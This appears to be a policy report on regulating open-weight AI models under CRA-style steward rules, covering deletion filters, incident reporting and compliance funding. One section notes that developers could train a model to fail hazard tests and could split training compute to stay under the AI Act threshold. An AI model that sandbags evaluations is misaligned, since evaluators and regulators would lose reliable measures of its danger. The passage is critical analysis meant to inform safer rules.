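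The universities never explained the filter in detail, but it would presumably have worked by matching hashes. If someone asked the universities to delete her phone number, they would add its hash to the file. A company running Apertus would hash pieces of the model's answers, compare them with the file, and remove any piece that matched before the user saw it. The phone number would stay in the weights but no longer appear in the answers, and the universities could suppress it without publishing it.

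The idea has weaknesses. The same number with a space in a different place has a different hash, unless the software first puts all numbers into a standard form. Someone could also hash every possible phone number, since there are few enough of them, and check the file to learn whose owners had asked for privacy. The filter protects nobody when a user doesn't install it, and the policy only "strongly" advised users to do so every six months. Someone who got the model from another distributor under the Apache licence might never have agreed to the policy.

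There have been no filter updates because there is no filter. On the download page for its first model, *Apertus 70B 2509*, the Swiss AI Initiative still tells users to check regularly for one, but states that none is currently available. On the page for version 1.5, it also says there is no filter, and that it will instead try to filter the data out of later versions and to release new weights at least twice a year.

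Nearly eleven months passed between the first version and version 1.5, so the team would have to work faster to keep its new promise, which faces its first test in late January 2027. Filtering the new data also doesn't remove what the model learned from the old data, because the team made version 1.5 by continuing to train the first version. The model may gradually forget a phone number it no longer sees, and the team's training method discourages memorising text, but neither is the same as deleting the number.

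*Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026), a paper on testing whether models reveal personal data, treats deletion requests after release as a reason to protect people beforehand. Differential privacy is a training method that formally guarantees a limit on how much any one person's data can affect the weights. But it usually makes a model less accurate, and requiring it for every public web page would be unreasonable. A fair duty would be to answer deletion requests, say honestly what the next version will and won't fix, and avoid promising tools that don't exist yet.

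### What a publisher can still do

A public notice is the easiest measure. The Linux Foundation's *Step 3*, a guide to the CRA for open-source projects, says that telling affected users will usually mean telling everyone, because most projects don't know who their users are. The Swiss team collects an email address from everyone who downloads version 1.5 from its page, so it can write to the canton of Ticino about a mistranslated legal term, but not to someone who got the weights from a mirror. A notice works well against accidental harm, because its readers want to avoid that harm. It does nothing to stop deliberate misuse, and if it describes a dangerous ability in too much detail, it may attract people who hadn't known about it.

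A corrected version helps the same people for longer, but it costs more. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* treats a retrained model as a new release that needs its own assessment, at least for privacy. A substantially retrained model should also need a new safety assessment. A university with no computing budget left may be unable to produce a corrected version, so the law shouldn't require one in every case.

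Removing a model from hosting sites probably stops some casual users. Thorn's analysis in Partnership on AI's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* includes removal among the measures that developers and hosting sites can take. Offenders still used Stable Diffusion 1.5 after it was removed, and a copy appeared on the same site that had hosted the original. A hosting site could look for exact copies by their fingerprints, but retraining a model changes its fingerprint. The publisher should still ask hosting sites to remove the model, because an email to Hugging Face takes ten minutes, and should keep a copy of the weights for investigators.

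The remaining option is to warn the authorities and the likely targets. This is often the only measure that helps against someone who already has the weights, because it doesn't depend on their cooperation. If a model is good at exploiting a type of flaw in hospital software, the software's maker, once warned, can fix the flaw, which makes the attackers' copy of the model less useful. The Stanford researchers did something similar when they reported the links to child-protection organisations, which can get the images taken off the web.

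Warnings work less well for biological threats because a new vaccine takes far longer to produce than a software fix, which a company can send out in days. An early warning could still help companies that make DNA to order recognise a dangerous request. For serious misuse, the law should prioritise a warning and treat new weights as helpful but optional.

### Who should hear about a flaw first

LAION complained that it had learned of the Stanford study from a Bloomberg journalist one day before publication, although the researchers had known of the problem for weeks or months. This goes against the normal software security practice of coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the person who finds a flaw tells the developer privately and allows time for a fix before making the flaw public. The CRA doesn't require such disclosure, but OpenSSF recommends it to stewards.

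LAION has a point. It took the dataset down as soon as it heard, and would probably have done so a few weeks earlier if the researchers had warned it privately. The researchers did tell the organisations best able to remove the images, which was arguably more urgent. But they had little reason not to tell LAION as well, unless they feared it would try to play down the findings.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes bringing software security practices to AI. Researchers would report flaws on a standard form and follow rules of conduct when looking for them. Developers would run disclosure programmes that accept many kinds of flaws, and would promise not to sue researchers who follow the rules. Shared infrastructure would pass each report on to everyone affected, since a flaw in one model often exists in others.

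Legal protection matters most to researchers who test closed models, because the company can close their accounts. Someone who tests an open model on her own computer needs nobody's permission, though she may worry about the licence. For open weights, the standard form and the shared infrastructure would be more useful than legal protection, because a university can't easily find everyone who has built on its model, and a report about Atria Dawn may concern Z.ai as much as the Shanghai laboratory that retrained Z.ai's weights.

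The waiting period before disclosure also needs a different purpose. In software, it gives the developer time to write a fix. If no fix is possible, the publisher can use it to warn likely targets and ask hosting sites to act. After that, there is little reason to keep the finding quiet, so a few weeks would often be enough, whereas software companies sometimes want months.

At present, where a report should go depends on the subject and the size of the model:

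- The EU's AI Office receives reports of serious incidents involving models with systemic risk, under Article 55 of the AI Act.
- California receives reports of critical safety incidents from developers of the very largest models, under SB 53.
- National CSIRTs and ENISA receive reports about software under the CRA.
- Data protection authorities deal with personal data, and child-protection organisations with abuse images.
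- The AI Incident Database collects public accounts of many kinds of AI harm, but it has no powers.

If the Swiss universities learned that a gang had used Apertus in an attack, none of these channels would clearly be the right one. They could call the police or a CSIRT and would probably get a sensible answer. But no one would be responsible for noticing if three universities called about similar attacks in the same month.

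A single address for all AI reports would solve this, as long as the people running it passed each report to the right specialists, since a CSIRT knows a lot about malware but very little about human viruses. Another CRA rule worth copying is in Article 15, which requires the CSIRT to inform the manufacturer without undue delay when an outsider reports an exploited vulnerability or a severe incident. With the same rule for AI, a publisher would no longer depend on a journalist's call to learn about a problem.

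### A hospital attack, by the clock

Suppose a future law applied the CRA's deadlines for reporting exploited vulnerabilities to serious misuse of open models. A Dutch university has published a general language model with 32 billion parameters. In March 2028, a gang breaks into a hospital's computers and encrypts its patient records.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Friday 10 March, 18:10 | A security firm working for the hospital emails the university. It has found the gang's server, with a retrained copy of the model and logs in which the model writes the attack code. |
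| Monday 13 March, 9:00 | A researcher reads the email. Nobody had checked the address over the weekend. |
| Monday, 11:30 | The copy's fingerprint matches none of the university's files, because the gang has retrained it. The team compares the weights themselves. |
| Monday, 15:00 | The weights are almost identical to the university's, and the logs look genuine. The university is now "aware", and the clock starts. |
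| Monday, 17:00 | The university checks that the maker of the hospital's software knows about the flaw the gang used. |
| Tuesday 14 March, 15:00 | Deadline for the early warning |
| Thursday 16 March, 15:00 | Deadline for the fuller notification |
| No fixed date | The final report is due 14 days after a "corrective or mitigating measure" becomes available. |

The early warning fits well. It can be a few lines long, and a day's delay matters because the gang may already be inside other hospitals. The sender also has to name the EU countries where the product is available, if it knows them, but this is pointless for a free download, which will nearly always be available in all of them.

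The weekend added a delay of almost three days, but the university missed no deadline because, under the Commission's test, it became aware only after an initial assessment. A small team can't watch its inbox day and night, but the law could at least require it to check every working day.

By Thursday, the university has to describe what users can do to protect themselves. But other hospitals, which may never have heard of the model, are at risk, not its users. The notification should therefore have to state who is at risk and what they can do. The university could say which software the gang attacked and describe how the gang's code behaves, so that other hospitals can look for it.

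The deadline for the final report does not work here, because it falls two weeks after a corrective or mitigating measure and it is unclear what would count as one. If the university publishes a new version that refuses to write such code, that might count as a corrective measure, although the gang still has the old version. If the software maker fixes the flaw, that might count as a mitigating measure, although the fix comes from another company and the gang can use the model to look for the next flaw. If neither counts, the report never falls due. The university would then have a small incentive to do nothing, since any improvement could trigger the deadline.

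The CRA's deadline for severe incidents avoids this because it falls a month after the 72-hour notification, whether or not there is a fix. The university would have to report by 16 April. But a fixed month would have been too early for LAION. It learned of its problem on or just before 19 December 2023, so its final report would have been due by about 22 January 2024, four weeks before it received any fingerprints from its partners. Under the rule for vulnerabilities, it would have had until 13 September 2024, two weeks after it released the clean dataset, and by then it knew what had gone wrong.

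An AI rule could combine the two. After a month, the publisher would report what it knew, whom it had warned and whether it expected to find a fix. If it expected one, it would file a closing report 14 days after the fix was ready. If it didn't, as with a university that could do nothing more about its weights, it would explain why and wouldn't have to report again unless something changed.

The 24-hour deadline should also be limited to tampering and attacks that may still be going on. When researchers find a dangerous ability in a laboratory test, the publisher needs time to repeat the test, because a false alarm about biological weapons would itself do harm. A week seems reasonable. For personal data in a training set, the deadlines in data protection law are enough.

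## Which organisations should qualify for lighter duties?

A law could require both a university and a large AI company to test a model before publishing it and to report serious misuse afterwards. People disagree about whether the university should have lighter duties or be exempt. If the university is treated differently, lawmakers also need a way to stop the company from claiming the same treatment.

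### Exempt, lighten or treat everyone alike

In 2023, while the EU was negotiating the AI Act, EleutherAI's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* argued for leaving open research largely alone. Hugging Face, GitHub, LAION, Creative Commons and Open Future also signed the paper, which said developers should be able to build open AI components together and post them in public repositories without coming under the Act. GitHub's announcement of the paper, *How to get AI regulation right for open source*, warned against regulating "upstream open source projects as if they are commercial products".

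Their best argument is practical. The European Parliament's draft would have required developers of large general models to set up a quality management system. That normally requires a definite end product and staff who know the law, and volunteer projects typically have neither. Developers would also have had to keep documents for ten years, but some open projects have no formal organisation to keep them.

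However, the six accepted duties of transparency, data governance, documentation and risk assessment for any such model that someone puts into service or places on the market. They also accepted heavier duties for models on the market, and for models in service above a threshold that the EU's AI Office would set and review. But they argued that posting a model in a public repository is neither putting it into service nor placing it on the market, so a university that only published weights would not have had even the basic duties.

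The six do not appear to have revised the paper together since the Act passed. EleutherAI has since worked with the UK's AI Security Institute on removing hazardous text from training data. This shows that a small nonprofit can do serious safety work on its own models, though it doesn't amount to support for a legal duty.

Others would reduce the duties rather than remove them. Tse and colleagues would let developers of models well below the frontier use simplified evaluations, and the EU chose light duties for free software when it created the steward role. The argument for this approach is mostly about cost. If a basic safety file adds only about 1% to the cost of training a large language model, a full exemption would save a university very little and might mean that nobody looks for dangers before release.

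The opposing view is that duties should depend only on a model's capability, because a dangerous model is just as dangerous when it is free. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, comes closest to this view. CEPS supports the AI Act's rule that a model with systemic risk is subject to the full set of obligations whatever its licence. It points out that a company achieves little by withholding a dangerous model if someone else soon publishes an equivalent. An attack using that equivalent would do the same harm if a charity had published it.

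CEPS's account of the danger seems sound, but the same duty is harder for some publishers to meet than for others. A company can spread the cost of a compliance team over many products, while a university group may publish one model every year or two. CEPS's argument also concerns only the most capable models, so one can accept it and still favour lighter duties for the rest. A law could base the required tests on a model's capability and the amount of paperwork on the publisher's circumstances.

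### Openness is easy to claim

Some governments give relief to open models regardless of who publishes them. In August 2026, the Trump administration reportedly exempted US companies' open-weight models from its voluntary review of new frontier models (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*; Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*). Such an exemption helps a very rich company as much as a university, and it covers the models that nobody can withdraw after release.

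Lighter duties for open models give companies a reason to call their models open. Cerqueira Da Costa (2026) argues in *Free, Open, and Untouchable?* that under the AI Act developers decide for themselves whether they qualify as open, and that regulators can't check. He reports that 97% of Chinese open models have permissive licences but only 12% disclose basic training data. His best-known example of "open-washing" is Meta, which promoted its Llama models as open source while keeping the training data secret.

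The exemption in Article 53(2) doesn't require public training data, so Cerqueira Da Costa goes too far in treating the missing data as a visible breach of the Act. A developer whose model is on the EU market may still breach the separate duty to publish a summary if it discloses nothing about its data.

Lawmakers could reserve the lighter duties for publishers that release their data and code as well as their weights. That would favour Ai2 and exclude most companies, but it could reward the wrong behaviour. Under the CRA, software counts as free only if its source code is public. Meshed Insights' *The CRA's Impetus To Openness* (2025) notes that a company that restricts its code to paying customers therefore cannot qualify as a steward. The European Commission says in its draft guidance that sharing code on a "restricted or conditional basis" isn't enough.

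If the same rule applied to AI, a biology institute that gave its weights only to vetted researchers would lose its lighter duties, and could regain them by giving the weights to everyone. Even Apertus might not qualify, because its download page requires users to accept a policy and share an email address. A safety law shouldn't penalise caution, so it would be better to require that independent researchers can examine the model and its data, on whatever terms are safe.

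### Five tests and how to game them

If openness is a poor test, lawmakers have at least five others to choose from.

| Test | Where existing law has something like it | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | The CRA's rule for nonprofits | Set up a nonprofit and sell it computing at a high price, so that profits leave it as "costs" |
| No monetisation of the model | The CRA and the AI Act's open-source exemption | Give the model away and earn money from related products, or start charging later |
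| Developer's revenue | California's SB 53 | Publish through a new subsidiary, or live on investors' money before making any sales |
| Training compute | The AI Act and SB 53 | Stop just below the threshold, or retrain someone else's model |
| Measured capability | The Commission's power to designate a model below the compute threshold | Test the model badly, or train it to fail the tests |

Monetisation is a harder test to apply to model weights than to software because of timing. OpenSSF explains that a steward which starts charging for its software becomes a manufacturer from then on, but not for the versions it released earlier. That is reasonable for software, since users gradually move to newer versions. But a company that gives away weights in March and starts selling services around them in June has already released the weights under the lighter rules and cannot recall them. An AI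 law could require publishers to declare their commercial plans before release and impose the full duties if they make money from the model within, say, a year.

Revenue is easy to check but is a poor measure of danger. Under a revenue test, a start-up with a billion dollars from investors and no customers would qualify for lighter duties, while a large university with a hospital might not. The choice of test is becoming more important in the United States, where Illinois has joined California and New York in passing a law on frontier AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

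Compute looks objective, but a developer can plan around it. For example, a team could train a 100-billion-parameter model on 16.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (16.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 9.96 × 10²⁴ operations

An organisation could train a model using just under 10²⁵ operations, the AI Act's systemic-risk threshold, and a partner organisation could then train it further. Under the Commission's guidelines, a modifier normally becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original compute, so the partner could add about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The finished model would have used 1.3 × 10²⁵, yet on paper neither organisation would have crossed the threshold. An authority would probably treat the two as one developer, but only if it noticed the arrangement.

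Measured capability is the criterion closest to what the law is meant to control, but the developer usually does the measuring. A team that wants a low score can write poor prompts, or train the model to refuse the test questions, knowing that users can easily undo the refusals. Even an honest team has an incentive not to look hard for dangers, because finding one would bring it more duties.

None of these tests works well alone. The most promising combination would give lighter duties to organisations that neither profit from a release nor act for someone who does, unless the model is too dangerous. The effect of the commercial test depends heavily on its details, as the CRA's own answers show.

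### Four publishers under the CRA's logic

If the CRA covered model weights as it covers free software, a consortium of three universities that gave away a language model and maintained it would probably be its steward, provided that companies built products on the model and regularly helped to pay for it. Universities are the kind of publisher the EU had in mind. Recital 17, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 25 Security attestation of free and open-source software* (2024), names academic research organisations among those whose work on free software the law should foster.

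The consortium should qualify for an AI tier too, with two changes. Its status shouldn't depend on commercial use, because a model that no company builds on can still help an attacker. And since the CRA assigns duties to whoever publishes the software and controls its releases, each university could say the other two are responsible. The consortium should have to name one legally responsible member before it publishes anything.

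A nonprofit would also be a steward if it trained models with money from five companies that all build products on those models. Under the CRA, it does not matter how a publisher financed its work. This is fine for ordinary faults, because each company must check its own product. But if the five companies effectively run the nonprofit, they can use it to publish a capable model for their benefit without any of them having a company's duties for the release.

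Under the Commission's draft guidance, a donation can count as a price if it brings "exclusive advantages that go beyond community perks". Early access to a model's weights or a veto over releases would be such an advantage. The CRA would probably still treat a nonprofit that gave donors these advantages as a steward, provided it spent its surplus on nonprofit aims, but an AI law should be stricter. Ai2, whose backers include Nvidia, should keep the lighter duties as long as its own staff decide what to publish.

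The third publisher is a company that gives away a model's weights and sells access to the same model on its own servers. The CRA places surprisingly few duties on such a company. In one of the Commission's draft examples, a company that publishes a free library for building user interfaces, and also uses it in a product it sells, is the library's steward, not its manufacturer. Orrick explains that software that runs remotely for users generally falls outside the CRA. So the AI company could be a steward for the weights and have no manufacturer's duties for the paid service, as long as it didn't sell the service through the downloaded model.

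This would greatly benefit large AI firms. If Amazon published a successor to Ergo under a free licence, it would have only a steward's few duties and could not be fined. The companies behind the other leading open models could claim the same treatment, so the lightest rules would apply to these models even though they are the strongest available for download.

The EU can defend this result for a software library, because the companies that build the library into products are responsible for its faults. Nobody downstream is responsible for the misuse of a model, so a company that sells access to its model shouldn't qualify. The AI Act already tends in this direction, since a developer that sells access may lose the open-source exemption. This rule would also exclude a three-person start-up that sells a little access to pay its bills, but lawmakers could give small companies separate relief.

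One objection is that companies may stop publishing weights if doing so brings full duties. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a trade to encourage more releases. American AI companies would get protection from antitrust law when they cooperate on security. In return, they would release capable open models on a predictable schedule, once the models had passed independent risk evaluations. So even a plan to increase corporate releases includes a check before each one.

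The last publisher is a company that moves its releases into a foundation. If the foundation spent everything left after costs on nonprofit aims, the CRA would treat it as a steward, whoever founded it. Moving software into a foundation can benefit everyone, because competing companies are more willing to contribute to a project none of them owns. But when the release is a model, the company may have done all the training and testing before the foundation receives the finished weights.

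The duties to test and disclose should therefore stay with whoever trained the model and decided to release it. The foundation could qualify for models it trains, or for later versions once it really controls them. A simple check is whether it could refuse to publish a model that its founder wanted released. If the founder appoints the board and owns the computers, the foundation probably couldn't refuse.

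### A ceiling for everyone

Lighter duties make sense only if the likely harm from a mistake is limited. If a model could substantially help someone make a biological weapon, its publisher's small budget is not a good reason to check it less carefully. The lighter tier therefore needs a limit on risk, above which every publisher has full duties, such as those in Article 55 of the AI Act.

A compute ceiling would be easy to run. A university can calculate its compute before it spends any money, and an authority can check the figure against the size of the model and its training data. But some of the models that most need attention are small. The 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 took about:

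6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.0 × 10²³ operations

The 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2, a biology model, used about 1% of the training compute that sets the systemic-risk threshold. If lawmakers lowered the threshold far enough to cover it, they would also cover the 8-billion-parameter version of Apertus 1.5, which was trained on 19 trillion tokens with about nine times as much compute and has no special knowledge of viruses. Evo 2 seems to have only modest hazardous abilities, judging by the tests so far, but a later biology model could be much more dangerous without using more compute.

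A ceiling based on measured hazard would match the danger more closely. Its main drawback is that a university would learn the results only after paying for the training. Tests are also imprecise, particularly in biology, and two competent teams could disagree about a model near the limit.

Lawmakers could use compute and subject matter to decide which models need testing, and the test results to decide whether the publisher keeps its lighter duties. For example, the law could require tests of general models above a certain amount of compute, and of all but the smallest models of DNA or proteins.

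Near the ceiling, the authority should run some tests itself. CEPS wants the AI Office to be able to evaluate models' hacking skills without relying on developers' statements. It says ENISA spent weeks asking Anthropic for access to Claude Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking skills. Access should be easier to arrange for a model the publisher already plans to release to everyone, since the publisher can hand over a copy a few weeks early.

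In the United States, a rule requiring official approval above the ceiling might also face a constitutional challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech and argues that any licensing regime should include free-speech protections in case they are. A deadline for the authority's decision and a quick appeal to a court would be sensible in Europe too, because a university can't keep a research team waiting for a year.

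Many universities couldn't afford to meet the full duties, so they would have to restrict access to a model above the ceiling or not release it. Supporters of open research could fairly object that this leaves the most hazardous models to large companies. But the alternative is to let publishers who can't afford to check such a model release it for anyone to download.

### Volunteers without an organisation

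The CRA places no duties on individuals who publish free software, and an informal group can't be a steward. Such groups are rare among publishers of large models, but they exist. EleutherAI was a volunteer group for nearly three years before it became a legal entity. BigScience, a year-long project that trained the multilingual model BLOOM, involved more than 1,200 researchers.

BigScience trained its model on a French public supercomputer, and few volunteer groups could train a large model without someone else's machines. A computing centre could therefore grant access only if a university or other legal body takes responsibility for the release. This would settle who is responsible before training starts, when the group still has a strong reason to cooperate.

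Volunteers could also form a small organisation. CPANSec, a security group in the Perl programming community, asked the Commission whether a steward owned by the maintainers it supports may give them money. Researchers who formed a cooperative to publish a model would face the same question. Ordinary pay for work on the model shouldn't disqualify the cooperative as a nonprofit, since the Commission's draft already accepts reasonable pay for contributors an organisation hires.

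An individual who publishes a small experimental model should have no duties. Individuals matter more to safety when they change a powerful model that someone else trained.

### People who retrain and republish

The CRA has a better rule for modified products than the AI Act has for modified models. Under the CRA, anyone who substantially modifies a product and puts it on the market becomes its manufacturer. Orrick explains that a software update can be substantial if it changes the product's purpose, significantly alters its risks or affects its compliance. The amount of work doesn't matter. By contrast, the AI Act's one-third rule would not cover the fine-tuning that Maiwald and colleagues used to restore a protein model's performance on viruses for less than $80.

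An AI tier should follow the CRA and base a modifier's duties on the effect of the change. Someone who fine-tunes Apertus to write better Italian poetry hasn't made the model more dangerous and needn't test anything. A laboratory that retrains a company's model for biology should test the model's biological abilities, but needn't repeat every other test. The CRA likewise doesn't require a modifier to redo tests for aspects that the modification doesn't affect. A nonprofit laboratory could do this work under the lighter duties, provided the resulting model stays below the ceiling.

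These duties would achieve little against someone who deliberately removes a model's safeguards and posts the result under a false name, though a hosting site could do more. CEPS wants the EU to place obligations on GitHub and Hugging Face because so many of the files pass through them. Both companies signed the 2023 paper, which praised draft EU laws for not treating public repositories as distributors.

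As a fair compromise, a site would have to remove a modified model once an authority had shown that it exceeds the ceiling, but wouldn't have to test every upload. This would stop some casual users but few determined ones. CEPS notes that when Italy banned the Chinese company DeepSeek's app within 72 hours, people could still download the weights.

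## Would duties without fines be met, and who would pay?

Nobody knows yet whether stewards will comply with duties that carry no fines. Their duties under the CRA start on 11 December 2027, so there is no record of compliance. The evidence so far is about preparation, and much of it comes from one survey.

### How ready stewards are

In January 2026, Linux Foundation Research and OpenSSF ran a web survey about the CRA. Of the 843 respondents, 66% were "not familiar at all" or only "slightly familiar" with the law (Lawson, *2026 CRA Awareness and Readiness*, 2026).

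The figure a year earlier was 62%. With samples of this size, chance alone could produce a difference of almost five points, so awareness may not have fallen. But there is no sign that it rose, despite a year of talks, guides and free courses.

The Linux Foundation recruited respondents from its subscribers, partner communities and social media. About 46% were in Europe and 26% in the United States or Canada, and nearly half worked in information technology. People who follow the Linux Foundation probably hear more about open-source law than most programmers, so the true level of unfamiliarity may be higher.

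Of the 404 respondents who knew something about the CRA, 54% were still trying to understand the difference between a manufacturer and a steward. Fines can't deter people who don't know about them, and 56% didn't know what the penalties were.

Of the 28 respondents who answered as stewards, 17 (61%) had a security policy for receiving and reporting security problems, and just under half had made progress on documentation that authorities could use. Lawson takes this as a sign that stewards are on track, but warns that the sample is small. Even if the sample were random, the true share with a policy could be anywhere from about 43% to 79%. The answers were also self-reported, and some of the policies may be narrower than Article 24 requires.

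Manufacturers, which do face fines, were not obviously better prepared. Of the 194 that answered, 41% expected to comply fully by December 2027 and 39% didn't know when they would. This suggests that fines alone don't produce early preparation. It doesn't prove that fines don't work, because manufacturers' duties are much heavier and the deadline was almost two years away.

### The white paper and its critics

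The main guide for stewards comes from the Open Regulatory Compliance working group, which the Eclipse Foundation hosts. The group's members include Microsoft, Siemens, Red Hat and Bosch. Rybczynska says the group started with an empty file and mapped every CRA article that mentions stewards. It invited comments on a draft in November 2025.

The white paper, which is 25 pages long according to heise online, gives practical examples of how stewards can set security rules and disclose vulnerabilities. It leaves some questions open, such as which national authority supervises a steward in complicated cases, and it doesn't help an organisation decide whether it is a steward.

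In the Eclipse Foundation's *Open Source Software Stewards and CRA Whitepaper* (2025) thread on the group's mailing list, one member raised a more basic objection to the draft. The member complained that the law's new category covers only organisations, which cost money to form and run, so in many cases it leaves out the maintainers, who are the people able to do the work. The member asked whether this would do the open-source community more harm than good.

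In volunteer software projects, a foundation can write a policy, but somebody still has to fix the code. This problem matters less for large AI models, because a university that trains one normally employs people who could test it.

In the same Eclipse Foundation thread, Elizabeth Mattijsen worried that companies would drop or take over projects that had no steward. Olle Johansson replied that a manufacturer is fully responsible for the components in its product, whether or not those components have a steward. Another participant didn't expect much from regulators but thought insurers would "become a regulating force", because the new product liability rules make insecure components expensive for companies.

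Insurers could have some effect on AI too. A company that builds a product on Apertus might have to show its insurer that someone had tested the model. But the insurer would have little influence over the Swiss universities, since non-commercial software falls outside those liability rules. It would also have no reason to care about a criminal who uses the model at home.

### A steward that maintainers own

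The Perl programming community has a more practical answer to the complaint about organisations. Perl programmers share their work through an archive called CPAN, and much of that work isn't backed by a foundation. At the German Perl Workshop in 2026, Salve J. Nilsen of the security group CPANSec proposed that maintainers create a steward of their own (his slides are on MetaCPAN).

The steward would be a nonprofit cooperative in the European Economic Area. A project could join by meeting a few minimum criteria, such as a cybersecurity policy and correct contact details. Its maintainers would co-own the cooperative and keep full control of their code, while the cooperative dealt with the authorities. It would serve only projects that want a steward and are used by a manufacturer. To pay for this, it would sell security attestations to manufacturers and spend the revenue on nonprofit work.

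The cooperative is still a proposal, and it depends on income from an attestation programme that the EU hasn't set up. It would also have a conflict of interest, because it would vouch for projects whose maintainers own it.

The shared organisation is worth copying for AI, though. A biology institute that publishes one model every two years can't sensibly employ its own testing team. Five such institutes could share a team, a reporting address and someone who understands the law.

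### What the EU has not finished

The first European standard for the CRA came out on 18 November 2026, and more than 30 others are in preparation, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. The published standard sets general principles for managing cybersecurity from a product's design to the end of its life. Following a standard gives a manufacturer a legal presumption of compliance only after the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Fermigier found no such citation for any CRA standard in mid-September, and the Commission's November announcement mentions none.

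Stewards don't have to follow these standards but may still be affected by them. In *Preserving Open Source Sustainability While Advancing Cybersecurity Compliance*, Neag, a policy adviser at OpenSSF, criticises a sample contract in a draft of one of the standards. The contract assigns suppliers tasks such as verifying vulnerabilities. Neag fears that companies will send similar contracts to volunteers who have never sold them anything.

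The attestation programme under Article 25 is further behind. In June, the European Commission was still waiting for a consultant's final report before deciding what to do next, according to the minutes of its *5th Meeting of the Expert Group on Cybersecurity of Products* (2026). An Eclipse Foundation project, *Cyber Resilience Attestations*, is drafting recommendations on what an attestation should contain and how users can check that it is genuine. In mid-September, Fermigier found there was still no working programme.

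According to the same minutes, the Commission was preparing guidance on how the CRA and the AI Act fit together, including on incident reporting, and tentatively aimed to adopt it by the end of 2026.

Money for stewards may also arrive late. Half of the stewards in Lawson's survey named financial support among their main needs, and 39% named legal help. In May, OpenForum Europe's *Public Letter* (2026) asked the European Commission for an EU Sovereign Tech Fund to pay for the maintenance of critical open-source software. In June, the Commission's *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026) proposed an "Open Source Maintenance Instrument" and financial help for creating steward organisations. But the maintenance instrument depends on the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028, after the stewards' duties begin.

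Solutions Magazine's *For the first time, open-source software is seen as a lever* puts the strategy's proposed budget at €2 billion over seven years, from public and private sources. It reports that cep, a European think-tank network, wanted more, and calls the sum clearly insufficient compared with the €264 billion that Europe spends on proprietary software each year. The comparison is a bit unfair to the maintenance plan, because keeping an encryption library secure costs far less than replacing Microsoft Office.

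The work is growing, however. Lawson reports that newly published vulnerabilities in about 14,000 open-source projects rose by 394% in the year to early 2026, perhaps largely because AI tools now find more of them.

### Getting a university to comply

An AI law modelled on the CRA would let an authority order a university to correct a breach. Such an order is most useful before the weights are public. If the authority learns that a university is about to publish a model without testing its hacking skills, it can tell the university to finish the tests first, which would delay the release by a few weeks. After release, it can do little more than demand tests and a public warning. To give the authority time to act, publishers would have to notify it perhaps two weeks before a release, which the CRA doesn't require of stewards.

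If the university ignored the order, it could lose its lighter status. The CRA has no such rule. A steward that breaks Article 24 is still a steward, because the definition depends on the organisation's activities, not its compliance. In an AI tier, a publisher that repeatedly ignored orders could face a company's full duties, including fines, for its next model. That would worry a laboratory that publishes every year, but not a team about to disband.

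Public funders have more leverage because they can act before the model exists. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Communication from the Commission* (2026) lists several grants for open models, including €20 million towards the €38 million OpenEuroLLM project, which also uses the EU's public supercomputers. The project has committed to publishing its training data and evaluation metrics and to complying with the AI Act and data protection law. None of these commitments amounts to testing for misuse. The June strategy says work on open models should take account of "appropriate safeguards" but doesn't define them.

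The US National Institutes of Health has long required institutions it funds for recombinant DNA research to follow its biosafety guidelines, and it can suspend or end funding if they don't. An AI funder could similarly hold back the last tenth of a grant until the publisher had finished its tests. A computing centre could ask for a release policy before training starts. Neither measure would affect a privately funded institute with its own machines.

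Hosting sites could reach some of those publishers by requiring a short safety summary before an institution posts a large model, much as the Apertus download page already sets conditions for users. This would work across borders, including for institutes in Abu Dhabi or Shanghai that a European authority may struggle to influence. But a publisher can post weights on its own server instead, and a hosting site that wants popular models has a reason not to be strict.

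Commercial users exert less pressure than one might hope. Lawson found that 51% of manufacturers wait for open-source projects to fix security problems, and only 34% regularly assess the security of the open-source components they use. Lawson also found that 39% didn't know whether they would contribute fixes themselves, and another 20% had decided not to. Some manufacturers may do better once the CRA applies in full. Even then, a company mainly wants to know whether a model will work safely in its own product, and has little reason to pay to test whether the model helps strangers write malware.

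Reputational pressure can work quickly, as it did with LAION's dataset and Runway's old image model, but in both cases an outsider had to notice the problem first. A public register would cost very little to run and could make such problems easier to notice by listing each release, whether its publisher had completed the required tests, and any order the publisher had ignored.

### Who could pay for the tests

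The sums are small by the standards of AI. Using the earlier estimate of about $49,000 per language model, safety files for fifty models a year would cost roughly $2.5 million, under 1% of what the EU's open-source strategy would spend in an average year. Who pays matters more for whether the results are reported honestly than for anyone's budget.

Public AI institutes have the most relevant expertise. But an institute that helps to design a safeguard, as the UK's did with EleutherAI, shouldn't also judge it, because it would be assessing its own work. Governments have a similar problem with models they pay for. The Commission funds OpenEuroLLM, wants Europe to have its own AI models, and also enforces the AI Act through its AI Office. If tests showed that a flagship European model was dangerous, the Commission would have reasons to want the result to get little attention. Having another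 country's institute run the tests would reduce this conflict of interest.

Funders could add testing to each grant, which would be the easiest arrangement to run. But funders usually want a published model at the end, and Nvidia, one of Ai2's backers, also sells the chips that people use to run open models. The grant should therefore pay a separate testing team the same amount whatever it finds, even if the publisher then cancels the release. Otherwise, testers who find a serious danger may lose their jobs by reporting it.

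The most disputed idea is that companies which build on open work should pay through an attestation fee. In April 2026, the Open Regulatory Compliance group argued in a joint statement, published by the Eclipse Foundation, that attestations could give manufacturers a structured way to fund security work. The money would go directly to each project, and basic documents would remain free. The Open Source Initiative had also asked for attestations to be a source of funding. In June, it noted that the Commission had promised to speed up the attestation programmes but hadn't mentioned funding.

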